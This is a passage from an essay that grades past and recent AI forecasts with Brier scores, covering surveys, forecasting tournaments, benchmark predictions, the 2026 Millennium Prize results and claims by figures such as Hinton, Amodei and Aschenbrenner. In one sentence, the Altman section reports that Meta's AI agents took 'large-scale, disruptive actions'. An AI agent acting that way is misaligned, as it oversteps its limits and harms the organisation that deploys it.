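In 1972 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, reviewed AI for the council that funded British science. His review appeared with replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine the elements of a program's knowledge grows much faster than the knowledge itself. Programs did well only when people had filled them with detailed knowledge of a narrow problem. The best chess programs played like experienced club amateurs, and even then they relied on human judgement, to which the computer added speed.

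Lighthill was more careful than Dreyfus about the future. He refused to speculate beyond 2000 and agreed with researchers who thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the 20th century. Nobody built one by 2000, so he scores 0.01. Some of the scientists who wrote to him thought the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. They would score 0.81 if they had predicted these outcomes instead of calling them possible.

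Lighthill was too pessimistic about at least one narrower task. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach." He set no deadline, but computers later learned to do it. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected to Lighthill's harshest verdict, which was on research that belonged neither to practical automation nor to brain science. Sutherland argued that this work had its own purpose, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour.

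The report may have helped make its forecast come true. According to a later introduction to it, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. But research continued in the United States, and nobody there had built a general learning system by 2000 either.

### Was everyone so optimistic?

Muehlhauser concluded that AI hype peaked from 1956 to 1973 and that people now exaggerate it. Most early AI papers contained no timelines. At a panel in 1961, John McCarthy, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false." Pierce, who admitted he was no expert, was "not at all converted." When Minsky offered some bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Shannon wrote in 1963 that the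 day when machines might get smarter than people and take over was a long way off, if it ever came.

Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to them. He thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce if he had spent more than 40 hours on it. He admits he can't really know, because he already knew how the debate turned out when he read it.

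Better evidence comes from a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI about when computers would show adult human-level intelligence.

| Answer | Share | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | None |

Only about a quarter shared the founders' short timelines, which supports Muehlhauser. But 59% expected human-level AI within 50 years, and they were wrong too. Optimism was therefore fairly common, but mostly milder than the famous quotations suggest.

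A second boom came in the early 1980s, when companies were buying "expert systems", programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser thinks people mostly hoped these systems would make money, not that they would lead to human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

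### A hundred years for Go

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*, critics responded to Deep Blue's 1997 victory by dismissing chess as relatively simple and naming Go, an ancient Chinese board game, as the true test. That year Piet Hut told the *New York Times*, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," and added that it might take even longer. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

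The wait was 19 years. Hut's forecast was wrong, but it is not scored because he said "may". A forecast of "not before 2097" would have scored 0.81. Hut's forecast is also poor evidence of what AI experts believed, because he was an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, according to Deccan Herald's *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*, which reprints a later article by the reporter who interviewed him.

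His pessimism had a sound argument behind it. Deep Blue relied on very fast search, and Go has far too many possible moves for that to work. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, and searched only some of the possibilities. That is close to the ability Dreyfus had said chess programs lacked.

IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes a game in August 2009 in which the program Fuego had a top professional, Chou, in serious trouble. They were playing on a 9×9 board instead of the full 19×19, so the game didn't show that victory on the full board was near, but it gave forecasters a good reason to doubt the hundred-year forecast.

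### Is AI always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to measure the pattern in past forecasts, starting with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

The most common forecast was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, made in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from everyone else. They also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected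 lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Good, Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups, and Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, had been counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong reclassified the predictions.

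| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years away | Forecasts over 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So the groups do differ, and the cluster remains, though it is weaker. This doesn't show who was more accurate, which would require some of the predictions to come true.

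AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that weren't about general AI from the 95 entries and added a few missing ones, leaving 65. All six predictions from before 1980 had time horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, this would happen only 1.6% of the time (½⁶), so the founders were probably unusually optimistic. People who made public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Muehlhauser adds that the collection isn't very diverse, since 41 of the 65 forecasts came from a close-knit group of 1990s futurists or from one blogger's interviews.

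Forecasters can keep moving the date for AI without being biased. If they give AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, they will always put the even-odds date 20 years away, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. But if that had been the true chance from 1957 on, the probability of no AI by 2012 would have been 0.966⁵⁵, or 15%. The long wait was therefore moderate evidence that 20 years had been too short, and forecasters should have lengthened their estimates somewhat.

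In their later paper on famous AI predictions, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement.

### How the 2016 survey did

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Rethink Priorities checked the median answers in February 2023. The surveyed researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were.

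The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 in the check, which rounded each one down to the nearest stated probability, or up to 10%. The published table shows where the errors were.

| Probability used | Milestones | Came true | Share of total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 74% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 26% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | Under 1% |

The researchers had underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in games and robotics. Most of the error came from six milestones that were reached although the researchers had given them a 10% chance: turning a photograph into video, transcribing speech, writing Python code, explaining a game's moves and two kinds of question answering. Four others, given a 50% chance, were not reached: three video-game tasks and folding laundry.

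A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A fairer baseline is someone who expected nine milestones but had no idea which ones. That person would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The researchers forecast the total well, but their forecasts of which tasks would come first improved the score very little. Their ranking still had some value, because shuffling the same forecasts among the tasks would give an average score of about 0.27.

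The researchers' timing also looks about right. Rethink Priorities calculated that the score would have been 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times later and 0.29 if 1.5 times sooner.

These differences are small enough that the grader's judgement matters. Changing the verdicts on two milestones had already moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. If two more of the tasks given a 10% chance, such as writing a good high-school essay, had counted as feasible, the score would have been 0.26. One commenter suspected the result was luck, because forecasts in the next survey, in 2022, still put years away some milestones that ChatGPT reached within months.

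The short-term results are little help in judging the survey's headline forecast, a median of 2056 for human-level AI. That forecast depended on how the question was worded. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

### What each side learned

Many AI researchers responded to the founders' failures by making fewer public forecasts. In 1984 a panel of senior researchers warned that expectations were too high and could lead to an "AI Winter", a collapse in confidence. Minsky and McCarthy began joking that AI might take from about four to several hundred years, which was more modest than Minsky's 1967 forecast but no more useful for planning. The 2016 survey was an improvement because it gave probabilities, which made it possible to find specific errors, such as its underestimate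 of progress in language.

Skeptics got better at naming definite tests, such as Go, but some still assumed that if no known method could pass a test, nobody would find one for a very long time. Lighthill avoided this mistake by ending his forecast at 2000. Anyone still saying "not soon" after that could not rely on his forecast and needed to look again at which methods were improving.

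## AI since 2022: surveys and forecasting panels

AI forecasting became much more common soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of these forecasts are easier to score than older ones because the organisers asked for probabilities or numbers and wrote the resolution criteria in advance. Most groups of forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, especially in mathematics. They predicted its wider effects more accurately, though they sometimes overestimated them.

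### Four benchmarks in 2022

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
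| MATH: competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version: recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. The best score almost reached that figure three years early.

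The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per person for each question, and the site limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 for a forecast without those limits. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for the 2026 MATH score.

Researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. If they had published a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, although it would have predicted the following month just as poorly. Forecasters could have learned from past benchmarks that such jumps happen. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

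### Two errors that cancelled out

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no bias in the forecasts overall, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new AI papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, but that could have been chance.

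Some of these measures have little to do with AI progress. One tracked the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another counted papers over a six-month period, and that number depends partly on conference deadlines. The overestimates are therefore weaker evidence than the underestimates.

The Metaculus forecasts on AI beat pure guesswork on about 70% of the questions. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers (higher is better). Prieto suggests the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort.

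### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, whose earlier forecasting records were mostly on geopolitics. By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

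| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Mean | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

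These Brier scores treat each result as a yes-or-no question, which is harsh on the forecasters for the three test scores because nobody had asked about those exact scores beforehand. If each probability is the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50% on such questions and have a mean Brier score of 0.33. Both groups did much worse. But all four results depended on rapid progress in language models, so the forecasters' errors are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

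Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

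Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how likely forecasters thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so the results can't show whose long-range views to trust.

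### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025. Most of the 421 participants came through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were much more enthusiastic about AI than most people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the participants' median forecasts with the results.

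| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human reference solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
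| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. While the survey was open, however, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast made before the announcement. The overall FrontierMath median was probably accurate in large part because some people answered afterwards.

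The revenue forecast was the furthest off. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times that figure. Applying the same growth to the $6.4 billion the companies were earning at the end of 2024 gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error. The rest came from these enthusiasts underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold in a year.

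Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question cannot be scored.

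People who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, but they were no more accurate.

### A panel overtaken within a year

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts for new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists and people at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The largest group, about a third, works on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

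Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, joined the panel and later compared its forecasts with what happened. He stated his conclusion in the title, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had a stake in the answer because he had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
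|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, end of 2026 | Typically well below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

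The experts' median forecast for FrontierMath was 75%, which implies an even chance that AI would beat 75%, so the forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. The experts misjudged the timing, since AI passed 75% more than four years early.

Todd thinks he went wrong partly by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to extrapolate the odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), instead of the percentage p. From 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later, the odds on FrontierMath grew about 34-fold. Nine more months at that rate would give 91%, close to the actual 94%. Measured from o3's 24%, however, the odds only doubled, and the same method would have forecast 55%. As with the protein-folding scores, the accuracy of the forecast depended on the starting point chosen for the trend.

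The panel's forecasts also went out of date quickly when experts had more recent information. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected this length, at 80% success, to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the same survey, the experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 slightly higher than they had nine months earlier, though their median date for AGI was still 2050.

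### The mathematics surprise of 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel forecast how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecasts from 277 experts were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

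Some of the more hopeful respondents pointed out that AI had just reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad, and that the head of DeepMind had said his company was close to solving one of the prize problems. The doubters replied that olympiad problems yield to known techniques in an afternoon, while the prize problems need new ideas. They also cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at that average rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is:

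1 − e^(−t/25)

This gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' first two forecasts were therefore almost the same as if they had assumed that mathematicians would use some AI help but continue at their old pace.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Its model proved that they can when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the solution that day. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had set the model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems a week earlier. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

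Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been using AI on closely related problems, said OpenAI began only after hearing about his work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release. Both teams relied on AI, so the dispute affects who deserves credit but not how the forecast is scored.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits it to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models.

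AI researchers had expected such results even later than the panel did. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median date for AI to solve an open mathematics problem of this kind was about 2054, or 28 years too late. A median alone doesn't determine a Brier score for 2026, but if the chance were the same every year, this one would imply a probability of about 4% by September 2026 and a score of 0.92.

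That survey belongs to the same series as the 2016 one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents and nearly the same questions as the earlier rounds. Analysts get a median date by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement, so the median dates are less exact than they look, though this imprecision is unlikely to account for a 28-year error.

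Researchers sometimes came to expect slower progress as they gained experience. In 2019, a separate team resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. The respondents' combined forecast for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*.

Many mathematicians were astonished too. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses to a large batch of results that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction." These reactions, like Ramakrishnan's surprise at AlphaFold 2, were recorded after the fact. But two surveys had also recorded experts' expectations beforehand, so the case for calling this a reversal is much stronger than it is for protein folding. The main weakness is that the surveys covered AI researchers,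 not mathematicians.

### Does the prize's waiting period change the score?

Under the panel question's awkward resolution rule, the answer is yes only if the Clay Institute provides "credible reports" by the deadline that AI has found a solution or substantially helped to find one.

The Clay Institute deliberately moves slowly. According to Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), it will not validate the Navier–Stokes solution for at least two years, so the process will run past the end of 2027. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award.

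But the rule requires a report, not a prize, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has already commented on both results. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled." On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance." A lenient grader might accept that as a credible report, but a strict one would notice that the institute still refers to "claims" about Navier–Stokes and is waiting for mathematicians to understand the Riemann proof.

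| Deadline | Median expert | Brier score if the proofs count now | Brier score if no Clay report comes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The waiting period alone could therefore change the 2027 forecast's score from very bad to nearly perfect. The scores based on the proofs are the right ones for judging what people expected AI to be able to do, but they are somewhat unfair to the many respondents who gave low numbers because of the wait. For example, someone who thought AI had a 50% chance of solving a problem by 2027, and that a solution would have only a 20% chance of being officially recognized in time, should have answered 10%.

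The later forecasts suggest that the wait wasn't the main reason for the low numbers. A straight line from 20% in 2030 to 60% in 2040 reaches 50% in mid-2038. Subtracting two years for the wait gives mid-2036, and even subtracting seven gives mid-2031.

### Vote shares reported as probabilities

Critics found a different problem with the panel's question about overall AI progress. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of that year, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

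A vote share differs from a probability. An expert who answers 23% might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid," and therefore that it has no chance of winning a majority. Another could reasonably give the same answer while seeing a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. After commenters pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now describes the figure as a share of panelists.

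Another complaint was that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, and there was no option for less. In it, AI could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. One of the researchers replied that "best match" also covers a future with even slower progress. This is true, but calling the scenario "slow" may still have influenced the answers. Neither complaint affects the questions on FrontierMath or the prize problems, which asked directly for a score or a probability.

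### What forecasters underestimated, and what they didn't

| Type of question | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | MATH, MMLU, olympiad gold, Cybench, OSWorld, unsolved mathematics | RE-Bench and FrontierMath in 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified, images altered to fool AI |
| Deployment | AI company revenue, AI assistance at work | – | Clean hydrogen, carbon capture |
| Consequences | – | Little effect on GDP and employment so far | Public concern about technology |
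| Inputs and research activity | – | – | Computing power and number of papers, 2019–2023 |

Most forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. That forecast was easy to get right because national economies rarely change much in a year or two, so its success is little evidence about the next ten years.

Customers paid for AI much sooner than even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected, which doesn't fit the idea that AI does well on tests while people find little use for it. But revenue can grow quickly from a small base without having much effect on a whole economy.

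The largest errors on capability questions came where AI was still doing badly when people made their forecasts. The best MATH score was 6.9%, and AI had never solved a Millennium Prize problem. Forecasts were much closer for video recognition and SWE-Bench Verified, where scores were already around 70%. Forecasters could tell little from low scores about how soon a test would become easy, and many seem to have inferred that it would stay hard for years.

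## AI since 2022: named skeptics and company leaders

Unlike members of a forecasting panel, who all answer the same question by the same date, public figures choose their own claims and wording, and their famous forecasts are mostly the ones that went wrong. To treat skeptics and company leaders alike, this section includes a forecast only if people quoted it widely, someone later checked or disputed it, and events can settle it. Nobody gets an overall score, because a few famous quotations aren't enough to support an average.

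The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, provides a complete forecasting record for comparison. Its authors grade their own year-ahead forecasts, and of the 69 they made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. If each forecast is assigned a 90% probability, the mean Brier score is 0.43 when partial successes count as wrong and 0.28 when they count as right. Both are worse than the 0.25 earned by assigning 50% to every forecast.

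An enthusiast's miss is called "late" below if the result has since arrived or mostly arrived, and "false" if it hasn't.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports that the number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number had grown by about 10% in ten years and that there was still "a huge shortage." An ageing population and wider insurance coverage had increased demand for care.

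These figures show that the advice was bad, but Hinton's forecast was about performance, which headcounts don't measure. In May 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of the narrower claim, but he made the broader one, which scores 0.81.

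The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience when Hinton made his argument in 2016, and found it compelling. When he and his co-authors later examined it for a book, they distinguished the single task from the whole occupation, which Hinton had not done. They listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take, using images during procedures, and overruling the machine when the doctor had information it lacked.

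Checking an AI's output also takes work. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even an AI more reliable than a skilled radiologist on certain images will make some mistakes a human would not.

### Musk, Altman and Amodei

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known AI forecasts and marked four as missed. One of the four was Hinton's. In the other three, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code.

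Musk and Altman both hedged their forecasts, so neither gets a score. Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year. Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year.

Altman's forecast was also partly right. Agents for everyday errands struggled to find users in 2025, but programmers quickly adopted coding agents. By September, customers were paying for Anthropic's Claude Code at an annual rate of more than $500 million. Agents have had more trouble with other office work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report that Meta abandoned a plan that would have cut some teams by 60%, and that its agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions."

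Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He didn't say whose code, and the figure would be much easier to reach at an AI company than across the whole industry. If he meant the whole industry, the forecast scores 0.81, but it looks late rather than false. Dan Luu, the engineer who graded Kurzweil, wrote in 2026 that a few minutes of human effort could now produce a fast text-search engine that would once have cost at least a million dollars in programmers' time.

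Amodei has also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. According to Fortune, he has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. The warning is hedged, and the period it covers ends around 2030.

The Ledger's one success shows why "hit" and "miss" are poor substitutes for probabilities. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting, in a dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. But Yudkowsky had put the chance at only 16% or more, and Christiano at 8%. If Yudkowsky meant 16%, his score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, so the "hit" was a poor forecast, though better than Christiano's.

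### Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its best-known claim was that AGI, meaning models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The claim is hedged, and its deadline hasn't passed.

His forecasts about inputs have held up well. He expected the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each to grow about threefold a year, which was roughly right for the first year. Investment in data centres has exceeded his projections.

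Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was to expect openly downloadable models to fade as American companies kept their methods secret. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the leading private ones and much cheaper. The most capable models are still private, which a defender could cite in his favor. But he also wanted the United States to guard its methods as state secrets, and the case for that is weaker if competitors catch up within months.

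The verdict on his revenue forecast depends heavily on the month in which it is graded. He had sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. In spring 2026 he looked far too optimistic, as OpenAI was earning about $25 billion and Anthropic about $20 billion. By July the two companies had reached a combined $100 billion.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI fully automates programming and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. It includes many numbers so that readers can check the forecast against events. The AI Futures Project, which produced the story, graded the first year itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

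| Item | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They measured the pace of events relative to the story. At a pace of 50%, a change that takes one year in the story takes two in reality. In February 2026, they estimated the overall pace at about 65%, so one year in the story corresponds to about 18 months in reality.

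The estimate depends on how they averaged. Their 65% comes from the averages for whole categories, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace, and they cared more about what AI could do with it.

They also drew the curve for coding time horizons wrongly in the original scenario. Progress was 66% as fast as the published curve but 104% as fast as the one their model should have produced. A strict grader would use the published curve, since that is what readers saw.

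By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the overall pace at 70–90%. The estimate had risen partly because of faster revenue growth. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The scenario is late so far. Its central claim can't be judged until at least the end of 2027, and even if the early predictions come true on time, the dramatic ones may not. In February, the writers calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace and computing power grew more slowly, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The scenario described the path they thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so it would be wrong to treat each of its dates as a 90% forecast.

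| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Late or false | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | Not at the whole job | Late at best on images, false on staffing | 0.81 |
| Musk, 2024: AI "probably" smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Not reached | False so far | Wrong, not scored |
| Altman, 2025: agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Mainly in programming | Late elsewhere | Not scored, hedged |
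| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed | Late | 0.81 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: AGI "strikingly plausible" | 2027 | Open | – | Not scored, hedged |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: open models fade | None | A few months behind | False | Wrong, not scored |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence | End of 2027 | Open | – | Not scored, a scenario |

### Marcus and LeCun

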